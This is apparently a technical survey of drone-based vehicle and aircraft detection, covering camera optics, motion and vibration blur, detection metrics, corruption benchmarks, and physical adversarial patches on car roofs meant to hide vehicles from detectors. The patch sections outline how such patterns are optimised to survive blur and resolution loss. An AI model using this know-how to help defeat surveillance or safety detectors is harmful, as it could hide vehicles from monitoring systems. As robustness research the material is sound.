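# Recognising vehicles and aircraft from moving platforms: environmental variation and adversarial robustness

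## How a moving camera recognises vehicles and aircraft, and what an adversarial input is

Vehicle and aircraft recognition from moving platforms is the automatic finding and naming of cars, trucks and aircraft in images from cameras on drones, aircraft and road vehicles. Traffic monitoring, driver assistance and the analysis of aerial photographs all use it. Neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules, now do most of this recognition. Images change with height, angle, speed, light and camera, so a network that does well on one sort of image may miss vehicles in another. People can also cause failures deliberately, for example by putting a pattern on a car roof that is computed to make a network overlook the car. The two problems are linked because a printed pattern reaches the network through the same air, lens and electronics as the car underneath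 it.

### From the scene to a list of boxes

When a drone films a road, light from the cars passes through the camera's lens to the sensor, a grid of elements that gather light during the exposure. If the drone or a car moves in that time, light from a single point on the car lands on several elements and the image smears. The elements cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of filters covers them. In the most common design, each block of four filters has one red, one blue and two green. Many sensors read out the picture line by line, according to *SoK*, a survey of camera security for autonomous vehicles (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024). They therefore record the bottom of the frame slightly later than the top.

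The raw values need several processing steps to become a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the conventional order. The camera subtracts the sensor's built-in bias, fills in the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, reduces noise, and balances the colours for the prevailing light. It then converts them to a standard colour space, compresses the range of brightness and encodes the result, often as a JPEG. Several of these steps alter fine detail, and manufacturers carry them out differently. The finished image also often sets the exposure of later frames, as Kühr and colleagues note, so a stretch of bright concrete can make the cars beside it look darker.

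The image is then resized, which can remove more detail than any earlier step. Ye and Kyrkou (2026), in *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring*, shrank every image to 640 by 640 pixels before testing their networks. One of their two datasets contains frames up to 3,840 pixels wide, and the widest of these shrink to a sixth of their width. If each pixel in such a frame covers 7.5 centimetres on the ground (the ground sample distance), a car 4.5 metres long lying across the frame spans 60 pixels before resizing and 10 after. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles and searching each one separately keeps the detail but takes more computation. Ye and Kyrkou cite accuracy gains of up to 14.5 per cent from one such method on aerial images.

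The shrunken image goes to a detector, a model that finds objects, draws a box around each, and gives it a class and a score. Its first layers (the "backbone") turn pixels into maps of features such as edges and textures. The middle part (the "neck") combines coarse and fine maps so that the detector can find both large and small objects, and the last part (the "head") predicts boxes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of YOLO v2, an early fast detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, so it always predicts 1,805 boxes, whatever the picture contains. Every box has a position and size, a probability for each of 80 classes, and an objectness score, from 0 to 1, for whether it contains any object. Software multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability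 and discards each box whose product falls below a set threshold. Where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score. The result is a short list of boxes, such as one for a car with a score of 0.91 and one for a truck with 0.64. The operator chooses the threshold, and lowering it picks up more faint, distant cars but also more false detections, such as rubbish bins labelled as cars.

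A classifier gives one label to an image or a crop without locating the object. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as vehicle or road, instead of drawing boxes.

The difference between a classifier and a detector decided an early dispute about attacks. In 2017 one group produced altered stop signs that misled a classifier at a range of distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors on the same footage, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed this to the cropping in the classifier tests, where the first group had cut the sign out of each frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, making near and distant signs look much the same. A detector's boxes sit slightly off the object by varying amounts, so the pattern appears at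 different positions and sizes within them. The detector also uses pixels outside the box, which cropping removes.

Eykholt and colleagues also argue that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which give only one answer to change. To hide an object from a detector, a pattern must keep the score low for every box that might contain the object. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives much the same reason in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, later built stop signs that a detector did miss, but only by greatly changing the signs' appearance.

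### What counts as finding a car

A predicted box almost never matches the true box exactly, so researchers measure how closely they match by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The same error in position lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a box 60 pixels long is 4 pixels too far forward, its IoU is 56/64, or 0.88. For a box 10 pixels long, the same error gives 6/14, or 0.43, so the vehicle counts as missed.

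Once boxes are matched to objects, recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. If an image contains ten cars and the detector finds eight of them with two false alarms, both are 0.8. Raising the score threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard summary for one class, average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies over its whole range. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. A stricter version, which *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) defines, also averages over several IoU thresholds for a match.

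A mean average precision (mAP) figure is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. The best detector that Ye and Kyrkou tested, a medium-sized YOLO model, reached 95.7 per cent on straight-down views of traffic from 150 to 250 metres. On VisDrone, a varied collection of drone images from Chinese cities, it reached 47.8 per cent, or 29.4 per cent under the stricter version of the metric. Its average precision for cars in VisDrone was 84.3 per cent, but bicycles, at 21.3 per cent, and other small or rare classes lowered the mean.

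The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of objects found in the clean image that the detector misses or mislabels when the pattern is present. If the detector finds eight of the ten cars in the clean image, and six of those eight when the cars carry patches, the rate is 2 in 8, or 25 per cent. The other two cars are left out because the detector missed them even without patches. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar images, uses the same formula for classifiers. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports the rate as undefined rather than zero when the detector finds no car in the clean image, because there is nothing to attack. It also subtracts the rate for an unoptimised object of the same size, since covering part of a roof can hide a car whatever the covering looks like.

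Other studies measure attack success differently, so their percentages can't be compared. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts an attack on a pedestrian as successful only if no predicted box touches the person, and it counts images instead of objects. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the objectness score drops. A car's score can fall by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will still report the car. A fall in mAP is even less specific, because it does not show whether the detector missed objects or mislabelled them. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) therefore measures the two outcomes separately.

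### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the original form, which NIST describes, the altered image stays close to the real one, often so close that a person sees no difference. In outline, the attacker works out how a small change in each pixel would move the model's score, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and repeats.

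An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern, computed against a model, that is placed on or near an object to make the model fail. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* with a printed sticker. When the sticker lay on a table among other objects, a classifier reported a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. The sticker worked in many scenes because they had computed it over many positions and sizes instead of for one photograph. Later researchers generally do the same and call the method expectation over transformation.

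A patch changes the scene before the camera records it, whereas older attacks change the pixels afterwards and so assume that the attacker already has access to the camera or the data link. Anyone with that access could do damage in simpler ways, which is one reason Du and colleagues regard purely digital attacks mainly as material for training more robust models. An attacker who controls only the scene has a harder job, because the printer cannot reproduce every colour on the screen, and sun and shade alter the colours it can. The pattern then goes through exposure, colour filters, noise reduction, compression and resizing, which leave very little fine texture at 10 pixels per car.

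Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test, including its internal parameters. Du and colleagues assume this access because it is the worst case for the defender. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on one model and tries it on another, hoping that both have the same weaknesses. An attacker may also send a hidden model many trial images and use its outputs to refine the pattern, but this is seldom possible with a drone in flight. How much less effective a pattern is on the second model depends on the conditions. Eykholt and colleagues computed a stop-sign poster against YOLO v2 and then tested it on Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design. Indoors, the poster fooled each detector in about 86 per cent of video frames. Outdoors, it fooled YOLO v2 in 72.5 per cent of frames and Faster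 R-CNN in 40.2 per cent.

In work on vehicles, the attacker's most common aim is to hide the object, which succeeds when every box on it scores below the threshold. A second aim is to make the detector report the wrong class, such as a car instead of a truck. A third is to make it report an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues had some preliminary success with this, using stickers that a detector mistook for stop signs. The attack success rate defined above does not count attacks of this third kind, because there is no real object for the detector to lose, so they appear as false alarms instead.

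### Ordinary variation, attacks, and the tests that separate them

Blur, haze and distance can weaken both a detector and an attack on it, so a lower attack success rate does not always mean that the detector finds more of the attacked objects. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cars in sharp frames, and 45 of those 90 once the cars carry adversarial patches. The attack success rate, which is the share of detected cars that the patches hide, is 50 per cent. In blurred frames, the detector finds 40 of the cars without patches, and 30 of those 40 with them. The success rate has halved to 25 per cent, but the detector now finds only 30 patched cars, down from 45. A lower success rate is an improvement only if the detection rate without patches holds up, so a study that reports only the success rate omits the more important number. *AdvScene* (2026) addresses this by reporting, for each range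 of views, the failures that the patch adds to those that occur without it.

We can calculate from optics how many pixels a car covers or how long its motion blur is, but not whether a given network will still find the car. To test that, experimenters add measured amounts of blur, noise or fog to ordinary photographs and count the objects the detector no longer finds. These tests measure the effect of each corruption alone, but in a real flight they occur together.

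The easiest way to test a patch is to paste it digitally into recorded photographs. Experimenters can make thousands of image pairs this way that differ only in the patch. However, the pasted pattern has not been through a printer, a lens or in-camera processing, and unless the experimenters imitate those steps, it is cleaner than any real object in the frame. Success in a digital test is therefore weak evidence that a printed patch will work. Lu and colleagues made three stop-sign patterns that all reliably fooled detectors when mapped into video. When they printed the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and filmed it from a passing car, two worked only occasionally. The third worked better, and it was by far the most extreme of the three.

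Tests in computer-rendered scenes let researchers control the viewpoint. Shrestha and colleagues rendered 12,562 frames with the camera's height and angle known exactly, a precision no drone pilot can match. Their virtual camera stands still for each frame, so the images contain no motion blur, and the weather is always clear. Such tests can establish how an attack depends on angle, but not how vibration affects it.

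Only a printed test takes the pattern through all the real steps from printing to detection, and it is slow and expensive. Du and colleagues filmed just three cars, with and without patches in separate videos, and could not cover every combination of light and movement, partly because flights need official approval. Their thousands of frames are also not independent trials, because they show the same three cars. Scale models are cheaper, since a small object close to the lens can cover as many pixels as a large one far away, but small samples limit these tests too. Shrestha and colleagues recorded no successes when they stuck printed patterns on die-cast cars. With so few trials, the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3 per cent, so the result is consistent with the 12.1 per cent rate in their simulation.

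## What optics predicts about altitude, speed and vibration

A drone's height, speed and vibration limit how much detail of a car reaches the detector, and most of these limits can be calculated with simple geometry before a flight. The examples below use the virtual camera from Shrestha and colleagues' rendered aerial scenes. Its frame is 1,280 by 720 pixels and covers 84 degrees horizontally, and its focal length is within 5 per cent of the published value for the DJI Phantom 4, a consumer drone. The figures assume a perfect lens, exact focus and clear air, so a real image holds less detail than they suggest.

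### Height and the ground that one pixel covers

Suppose the camera points straight down from a height h. Light from two points on the ground, a distance L apart, passes through the lens and lands on the sensor at two points LF/h apart, where F is the focal length. Dividing by the width of one pixel on the sensor turns this into a number of pixels, fL/h, where f is the focal length counted in pixel widths. The virtual camera has a focal length of 3.43 millimetres and pixels 4.82 micrometres wide, so f is about 711 pixels. Setting this number to 1 gives the ground sample distance,

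g = h/f.

At 40 metres, g is 40/711 metres, or 5.6 centimetres. A car 4.5 metres long therefore spans 80 pixels, and a pattern 2 metres wide on its roof spans 36. The pattern spans 71 pixels from 20 metres and 24 from 60 metres. The number of pixels inside the pattern falls with the square of the height, so climbing from 20 to 60 metres should reduce it ninefold. In the frames that Shrestha and colleagues rendered, the median visible area of the target vehicle fell from 5,455 pixels to 694 over that range, a nearly eightfold drop that is close to the prediction.

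Strictly, h is the distance from the camera to the surface in view. The roof of a lorry 4 metres tall is 36 metres below a drone flying at 40 metres, so it looks 11 per cent larger than the same shape painted on the road. Resizing the image matters more, because shrinking the frame to 640 pixels across doubles the ground covered by each pixel to 11 centimetres at 40 metres and leaves 18 pixels across the 2-metre pattern.

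### Blur from forward flight and from rotation

During an exposure of t seconds, a drone flying at speed v moves a distance vt, and the image of a parked car moves vt/g, or fvt/h, pixels across the sensor. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and an altitude of 40 metres, a drone moves 25 centimetres during an exposure of 1/60 of a second, about the longest possible for a camera recording 60 frames a second. This smears the car over 4.4 pixels. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second, which needs good light, reduces the smear to 0.27 pixels, too little to notice. NTNU's *Preventing motion blur in drone mapping* (2021) accordingly lists low altitude, poor light and high speed as the conditions in which blur becomes a problem.

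Survey planners use the formula to find the highest speed that keeps blur within an acceptable limit, as *Minimum time trajectory generation for surveying using UAVs* (2022) does. If the limit is one pixel at 40 metres, the virtual camera can fly at up to 3.4 metres per second with the 1/60-second exposure and up to 56 metres per second with the 1/1000-second one. For a moving car, v is the drone's speed relative to the car. A drone that keeps pace with the car records it sharply and blurs the road, while one that flies towards it at the same speed blurs it twice as much as it would a parked car.

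Image motion from camera rotation, by contrast, does not depend on height. If the camera turns at ω radians per second, the centre of the image moves by about fωt pixels. Kawachi (1965), in *Image Motion Due to Camera Rotation*, reported that low-flying aircraft sometimes pitch or roll at 10 degrees per second. At that rate, the virtual camera smears the image by 2.1 pixels in 1/60 of a second.

The two formulas have the same form. Brown, of the optics company Perkin-Elmer, pointed out in 1965 that the ratio of speed to height is an angular speed, the rate at which the ground appears to swing past the camera. At a speed of 15 metres per second and a height of 40 metres, this rate is 0.375 radians, or about 21 degrees, per second, roughly twice Kawachi's 10 degrees per second. At the same speed, it falls to Kawachi's rate at 86 metres, and above that height rotation at Kawachi's rate causes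 more blur than forward motion does.

The table gives both kinds of blur for the 1/60-second exposure, first in pixels and then as a length on the ground.

| Height | Ground per pixel | 2-metre pattern | Blur from flight at 15 m/s | Blur from rotation at 10° per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.8 cm | 71 pixels | 8.9 pixels (25 cm) | 2.1 pixels (6 cm) |
| 40 m | 5.6 cm | 36 pixels | 4.4 pixels (25 cm) | 2.1 pixels (12 cm) |
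| 60 m | 8.4 cm | 24 pixels | 3.0 pixels (25 cm) | 2.1 pixels (17 cm) |

The lengths in brackets give the size of the blur on the car. Climbing reduces the flight blur in pixels only because each pixel covers more of the car. The blur still covers 25 centimetres of roof, so climbing recovers no detail. Rotation blur gets worse with altitude because it stays at 2.1 pixels, which cover more of the car from higher up.

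A lens with four times the focal length gives the same 5.6 centimetres per pixel from 160 metres as the original lens gives from 40, and the flight blur is again 4.4 pixels. However, the rotation blur rises to 8.3 pixels. Cameras that zoom in from a great height therefore need much better stabilisation than wide-angle cameras flying low.

To combine blurs from independent random motions, Kawachi takes the square root of the sum of their squares, so 4.4 and 2.1 pixels give 4.9, a typical value over many frames. In any one frame the two may point the same way and add up to 6.5 pixels, or oppose each other and leave 2.4. The simple formula for pitch blur, fωt, holds only near the centre of the picture. Kawachi's exact expression is (f + x²/f)ωt, where x is the distance from the centre in the direction of flight. If the long side of the frame lies along the flight path, 2.1 pixels of blur at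 the centre become 3.7 at the front and back edges. Turning about the vertical axis leaves the centre sharp and blurs the corners.

The usual way to simulate motion blur, a single straight smear across the whole frame, is therefore a simplification. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026) explains that because a drone photographing crops moves and turns during the exposure, objects at the edge of the image smear along different paths from those in the middle, so no single correction can sharpen the whole image.

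### Vibration

The blur from a vibrating camera depends on how long the exposure lasts compared with one full swing of the vibration. If the image moves 1 pixel to each side of its resting position and the exposure lasts for many swings, every point smears over 2 pixels, and a longer exposure doesn't worsen the blur. Boreman (2001), in *Vibration MTF*, adds that most of the light lands at the two ends of the smear, where the image stops and reverses direction, so fast vibration tends to make an edge look double.

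If the exposure is much shorter than one swing, the blur depends on when in the swing the exposure happens to fall. At 50 swings per second and an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the image smears by 0.31 pixels in the middle of the swing and by about 0.01 at the turning point. Wulich and Kopeika calculated in *Image Resolution Limits Resulting from Mechanical Vibrations* (1987) that a sharper image becomes noticeably more likely as the exposure gets shorter relative to the swing. In experiments that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in April 2025, slow vibration likewise affected images at random, while the damage from fast vibration was predictable from its amplitude and the exposure time. A detector working on video from a slowly shaking camera can therefore miss a car in one frame and find it in the next, although neither the car nor anything on its roof has changed.

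*A Survey of Practical Design Considerations of Optical Imaging Stabilization Systems* (Rodin, Andrade and colleagues, 2019) describes flight tests on a rotary-wing drone carrying a motion sensor. The testers traced vibration peaks at 40, 80, 160 and 320 cycles per second to the payload, one at about 50 to the rotors and one at about 270 to the airframe. In a 1/60-second exposure, the rotor vibration completes five-sixths of a cycle, enough to smear a point over nearly the full width of its swing. In 1/1000 of a second it completes only a twentieth of a cycle and causes little blur. The airframe vibration can still blur the image at that shorter exposure, because it completes more than a quarter of a cycle. If it moves the image 1 pixel each way, the blur can reach 1.5 pixels.

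Large helicopters vibrate more slowly. *The AIDSS Module for Data Acquisition in Crisis Situations and Environmental Protection* reports vibration in a camera pod under a Mi-8 at about 3.2 cycles per second, the turning rate of the main rotor, and infers another component at 16 cycles per second from the rotor's five blades. The the second component had to be inferred because the instrument stored only 20 readings per second, too few to directly measure vibration above 10 cycles per second. At these rates, most exposures cover only a small part of one vibration cycle.

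The size of the blur depends on the angle through which the camera swings as well as on the vibration frequency. Sideways shaking has little effect, since a one-millimetre shift moves the image of a car 40 metres away by only 0.02 pixels. A tilt of a tenth of a degree moves it by 1.2 pixels. The lens can also shift relative to the sensor, and a few thousandths of a millimetre are enough to move the image by one pixel. Rodin and colleagues cite a study in which a loosely fitting fisheye lens moved the image by up to 5 pixels.

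The survey describes a simulation of vibration at 50 cycles per second, with pixels 9 micrometres wide and an exposure of one full cycle. An amplitude of about half a pixel made no visible difference. At about one pixel the edges of the picture lost quality, at two the whole picture was blurred, and at more than four it was badly degraded. People judged these images by eye, so the results are a guide to visible quality, not to what a detector can tolerate.

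### Gimbals and stabilisation

Most drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that turns the camera to counter the aircraft's motion. Gašparović and Jurjević (2017), in *Gimbal Influence on the Stability of Exterior Orientation Parameters*, tested a cheap one on outdoor flights at 4 metres per second and 40 to 70 metres. The camera's pitch and roll still varied between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.7 degrees, but were about six times steadier than without the gimbal. The
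 study measured the camera's direction only about every two seconds, too rarely to show much about blur. A drift of 1.7 degrees moves the virtual camera's picture by 21 pixels, but if the drift takes a second, it blurs each 1/60-second frame by only a third of a pixel.

Movement within the exposure depends on jitter, the fast trembling that remains after stabilisation. Rodin and colleagues cite a classification that counts a gimbal as low-performance if its jitter exceeds 250 millionths of a radian. That threshold is equivalent to 0.18 pixels on the virtual camera, and would be 2.5 pixels with a lens fourteen times as long.

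Motors cannot follow the fastest vibration, so builders put soft dampers between the airframe and the camera. The dampers suppress vibration well above their natural frequency but can amplify vibration close to it. In drone tests described in the survey, the chosen damper greatly reduced the overall vibration but slightly amplified the rotor vibration at 50 cycles per second, which was close to the damper's natural frequency. Analysts could enlarge images from the Mi-8 seven or eight times before they saw blur with the dampers working, but only two or three times with them blocked.

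Some cameras also shift the lens or sensor during the exposure to cancel the movement. Software that steadies a video afterwards helps a detector less, because it aligns the frames but doesn't remove the blur within each one.

These devices remove much of the rotation and vibration but do not correct for the drone's movement over the ground. *Motion Blur Modeling for Multi-rotor and Fixed Wing UAVs* compares calculated blur with field data from both types of aircraft and concludes that designers can deal with blur from rotation in most cases. The remaining blur depends on speed, altitude, exposure time and the angle that one pixel covers.

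### Rolling shutter

If a sensor records its rows one after another, the rows show the scene at different moments, even though an exposure of 1/2000 of a second may keep each row sharp. In *The Fast and the Distorted*, Verhoeven (2026) gives typical delays between the first and last row of 17 to 100 milliseconds for electronic shutters in consumer cameras and about 3.3 milliseconds for mechanical ones. In *Photogrammetric Accuracy and Modeling of Rolling Shutter Cameras*, Vautherin, Rutishauser and colleagues (2016) estimated this delay at 74 milliseconds for the DJI Phantom 2 Vision+ and 30 milliseconds for the DJI Inspire 1, and the manufacturer confirmed both figures.

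The displacement over a whole frame is given by the blur formula, with the readout time in place of the exposure. Pix4D's *Rolling shutter correction* gives the example of a Phantom 2 flying at 8 metres per second and an altitude of 70 metres. The drone advances almost 60 centimetres during the readout, which puts the bottom of the picture 10 pixels out of place. This displacement matters for mapping but not for detecting cars, because a car fills only a few of the rows. If the virtual camera has the 33-millisecond readout that Pix4D lists for the Phantom 4, and flies at 15 metres per second and 40 metres, the displacement is 8.8 pixels over all 720 rows but only about 1 pixel over the 80 rows that a car occupies. The car looks about 1 per cent too long or too short, or slightly slanted if the drone flies parallel to the rows.

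The effect is more serious with vibration. During those 33 milliseconds, airframe vibration at 270 cycles per second goes through nearly nine cycles, one for every 81 rows, so a single car can have wavy edges from end to end. Blur may also differ from row to row, because the camera exposes some rows at the turning point of the swing and others in the middle. *A Grassroots Remote Sensing Toolkit* describes photographs from phones fixed to drones without dampers, in which the blur appeared in stripes that followed the camera's rows, not the direction of flight. Such stripes could leave a pattern on a car roof sharp at one end and smeared at the other.

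### How blur removes fine detail

Blur replaces each point in the picture with an average over the length of the smear. The effect on a pattern depends on how coarse the pattern is. Imagine stripes painted across the direction of flight, with one light and one dark stripe every p pixels. A smear of b pixels multiplies their contrast by

sin(πb/p) / (πb/p).

When b equals p, each point averages one light and one dark stripe, so the area turns an even grey. Stripes that repeat at twice the smear length keep 64 per cent of their contrast, and those that repeat at four times the smear length keep 90 per cent. With the 25-centimetre smear from forward flight, stripes repeating every 25 centimetres vanish, those repeating every 50 centimetres lose about a third of their contrast, and those repeating every metre hardly change. Stripes that repeat at less than the smear length may reappear faintly,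 some with light and dark swapped, but with at most 22 per cent of their contrast. Stripes that run along the direction of flight keep all their contrast.

Engineers describe such a process as a filter that passes coarse detail and blocks fine detail. Fast vibration also acts as a filter, but with a different response curve. A swing of 1 pixel to each side removes stripes that repeat every 2.6 pixels.

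Small blurs reduce resolution only slightly because the pixels already limit it. An image can show stripes only if each pair of light and dark stripes spans at least two pixels. In Kawachi's approximate rule for small blurs, the square of the combined limit is the sum of the squares of the blur and the existing limit. By this rule, with a two-pixel limit, the 0.27-pixel blur from a 1/1000-second exposure reduces resolution by less than 1 per cent, and the 2.1-pixel blur from rotation reduces it by about 30 per cent.

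### The band limit

Even a perfectly still camera removes fine detail, because each pixel records one average for the area it covers. Suppose a pattern consists of R cells across a width of s metres. Each cell is s/R metres wide, so the number of cells side by side within one pixel is

Rg/s.

Shrestha and colleagues use this formula to limit how much detail of a roof pattern a camera can capture. With 256 cells across 2 metres, each cell is about 8 millimetres wide. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, each pixel spans about 7.2 cells in each direction and so covers about 51 cells. The camera therefore reduces the pattern's 65,536 cells to about 1,300 pixels, and the finest detail never reaches the model. For example, a fine chequerboard of red and green appears as a dull brownish yellow.

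There are 3.6 cells per pixel from 20 metres and 10.8 from 60 metres. The drone would have to descend to 5.6 metres to record one pixel for every cell. A sensor with three times as many pixels across the same view would reduce the figure at 40 metres to 2.4, but only if blur did not blend the extra pixels together and the software did not shrink the frame again afterwards. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels across raises the 40-metre figure to 14.

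Because the averaging is imperfect, fine stripes whose spacing nearly matches that of the pixels can produce broad false bands, as a striped shirt does on television. The bands shift with every small movement of the camera, so an attacker could hardly rely on them.

### Slanted views

Few cameras look straight down all the time. When the line of sight tilts away from the vertical by a nadir angle θ, the distance to the car grows from h to h/cos θ, so each pixel covers more of the car. The roof is also tilted to the line of sight, so it appears shorter by a further factor of cos θ in the direction away from the camera, an effect called foreshortening. Maset and Fusiello (2024) define the ground sample distance between neighbouring pixels in a stated direction, because it differs between directions in a slanted view.

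From a drone 40 metres up, a square 2-metre pattern covers 36 by 36 pixels when viewed from directly above. At the same height, it covers 31 by 27 pixels at 30 degrees from vertical, 18 by 9 at 60 degrees and 12 by 4 at 70 degrees. By 70 degrees it has lost 96 per cent of its pixels, and each remaining pixel spans about 60 of the 256 cells along the foreshortened direction. Shrestha and colleagues rendered scenes at angles up to 70 degrees, where foreshortening alone reduces the roof's apparent length to 34 per cent of its length from overhead.

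Meanwhile, the side of the car comes into view. At 60 degrees, an upright side 1.5 metres tall spans about 12 pixels of image height, while the roof pattern is reduced to 9. The detector can then use the wheels, doors and windows, which a roof pattern does not cover.

### What the calculations imply for attacks

A pattern that depends on detail a few millimetres across cannot work from 40 metres, even if its design file fools a detector when fed straight into the model. Digital tests that paste the pattern into a drone photograph at its proper size account for this loss of detail, because they shrink 256 cells to 36 pixels. They still omit the blur from the drone's movement unless someone adds it.

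Adversarial patterns may still work despite these limits. A patch of 36 by 36 pixels with three colour values each gives an attacker nearly 4,000 numbers to choose, and broad shapes pass through every filter described above. An attacker who knows the filters can also include them when computing the pattern, so that the optimisation favours only coarse shapes. Shrestha and colleagues remove detail beyond the band limit while they compute their patterns. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) reports that motion blur makes patches less successful, and adds a model of the drone's movement to the computation to counter the blur.

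The same filters also act on the car. A smear of 4.4 pixels leaves the outline of an 80-pixel car easy to see but merges a door pillar 10 centimetres wide into the windows beside it. Whether the filters degrade the detector or the attack more depends on which shapes the network relies on. In the rendered scenes, attacks on one segmentation model grew weaker with height and with angle, as the band limit would suggest. But the formula has no term for the network, so it could not have predicted how steeply the attacks would weaken, or that another model would behave differently when given the same pixels.

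## Tests under ordinary blur, noise, weather and changes of altitude

Corruption benchmarks are the standard way to measure how much accuracy a detector loses in poor images. Researchers take good photographs in which people have already labelled the objects, degrade copies by computer, and compare the detector's scores on the copies and the originals. The copies show the same objects in the same places, so the labels still apply and any drop in score must come from the degradation.

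Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 as a degraded copy of a large collection of everyday photographs. It has 19 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital changes such as JPEG compression), each at five strengths. Other researchers have since applied much the same corruptions to road scenes, aerial photographs and drone video.

### Eleven detectors on degraded aerial images

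*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applies all 19 corruptions, at five strengths each, to DOTA, a collection of aerial images whose 15 labelled classes include planes, helicopters, small and large vehicles, and harbours. This produces 95 degraded versions of each of the 937 test images. The paper tests eleven detectors trained only on clean images.

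Each detector gets two scores: its mAP averaged over all the degraded versions, and that average as a share of its mAP on clean images. RoI Transformer, a detector designed for objects that may point in any direction, scored 76.1 per cent on clean images and 39.9 on degraded ones, so it kept 52 per cent of its accuracy. Oriented R-CNN scored 75.7 on clean images and 40.7 on degraded ones. Ten of the eleven detectors kept between 52 and 55 per cent, and the other, ReDet, kept 60.

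These averages hide large differences between corruptions, as the table shows.

| Corruption | Share of clean accuracy kept (lowest to highest detector) |
|---|---|
| Noise, four types | 27–35% |
| Blur, five types | 50–58% |
| Motion blur alone | 54–63% |
| Zoom blur alone | 19–24% |
| Weather, five types | 62–73% |
| Digital changes, five types | 64–69% |
| JPEG compression alone | 65–70% |
| Clouds, in a separate test | 79–86% |

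For the cloud test, He and colleagues cut real clouds out of satellite pictures and laid them over the clean images. Clouds reduced accuracy less than most other corruptions because they cover only part of a picture, and detection in the gaps hardly changes. Under the clouds, accuracy fell more for small vehicles than for planes. The scores in the table are averages that include harbours and sports grounds as well as vehicles, so the loss for cars alone may well be greater.

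He and colleagues replaced the backbone of RoI Transformer with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of about the same size. The score on clean images fell slightly, from 76.1 to 75.0, but the score on degraded images rose from 39.9 to 47.8. Under one common type of noise, it rose from 19.8 to 33.3. Scores on clean images are therefore a poor guide to which detector will cope best with degraded ones.

Making the backbone bigger helped in one family of networks but not in another. The largest Swin Transformer kept 62 per cent of its clean accuracy and the smallest kept 56, while tripling the number of layers in a ResNet brought no improvement. Larger networks are also harder to run in the air. On a small computer limited to 10 watts, Ye and Kyrkou could run a detector with 20 million parameters at only 11.5 frames per second, and the largest Swin has 197 million.

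### Combined corruptions in drone video

*Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar benchmark, UAV-C, for trackers. A tracker receives a box around one object in the first frame of a video and has to follow that object through the rest. UAV-C applies 18 corruptions at different strengths to 193 drone videos, producing 9,843 degraded videos. The abstract uses "adversarial" for the group of corruptions made up of fog, rain, snow, frost and spatter, and UAV-C contains no adversarial attacks.

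Liu and colleagues score each tracker by how well its box overlaps the true one, averaged over every possible threshold for a match. The twelve trackers scored between 57 and 69 per cent on the original videos and lost, on average, between 18 and 29 per cent of that score on the degraded ones. They had different weaknesses. For example, low contrast cut SiamAPN++'s score from 57.9 to 37.0 per cent but lowered TransT's by only four points.

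Four of the corruptions are combinations, which most benchmarks leave out. If two corruptions acted independently, a tracker that kept 97 per cent of its score in rain and 80 per cent under noise would keep about 77 per cent under both. The table compares such estimates with the measured losses, averaged over the trackers.

| Corruption | Measured loss of success | Loss expected if effects were independent |
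|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3% | |
| Defocus | 14% | |
| Gaussian noise | 20% | |
| Rain and defocus | 19% | 17% |
| Defocus and noise | 36% | 31% |
| Rain and noise | 39% | 23% |
| Rain, defocus and noise | 51% | 34% |

Rain alone caused almost no loss, but adding it to noise nearly doubled the loss from noise. These estimates assume that each corruption was as strong in the mixture as it was alone, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Even so, adding up the results of single-corruption tests would badly underestimate the loss on a wet, dark evening. But a single corruption can sometimes do more damage than a combination. Zoom blur, the outward streaking in an image when the camera moves quickly towards its subject, reduced success by 68 per cent on its own.

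### Synthetic blur and a real shaking camera

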